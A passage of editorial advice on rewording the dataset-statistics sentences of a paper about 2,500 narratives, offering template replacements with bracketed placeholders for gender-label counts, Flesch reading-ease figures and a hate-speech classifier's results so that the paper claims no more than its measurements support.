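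> [Name and version of the coreference pipeline], which assigns gender by [rule], labelled 61% of the [number] gendered mentions in the 2,500 narratives male and 39% female. It assigned no gender to [number] other mentions. It correctly labelled [share] of male mentions and [share] of female mentions in [number] randomly chosen narratives with human labels. In [comparable stories], the same pipeline labelled [share] of gendered mentions male.

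If nobody checked the pipeline, the third sentence should say so. The last sentence replaces the expectation of an even split with a measured comparison.

The original sentence on language complexity converts the scores to school grades and cites their range as evidence of a considerable spread. This version leaves out the grades and reports the spread in a way that two odd narratives can't distort:

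> The narratives have a mean Flesch reading ease of 66.5, calculated with [software and version], and a median of [median]. The middle 90% of scores run from [5th percentile] to [95th percentile]. The formula uses only word and sentence length, and nobody tested how well readers understood the narratives. The lowest score, −41.5, is for a narrative in which the software counted [number] words and [number] sentences.

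The original sentence on abuse reports "no instances of hate or toxic speech in the dataset". The classifier has no category for toxicity, and its output can't establish that hate speech is absent, so the sentence should claim much less:

> Davidson and colleagues' 2017 hate-speech classifier ([version]) labelled [number] of the 2,500 narratives as offensive language and none as hate speech [before or after any manual review]. It was trained on tweets, and its recall on short stories is [recall, or "unknown"].
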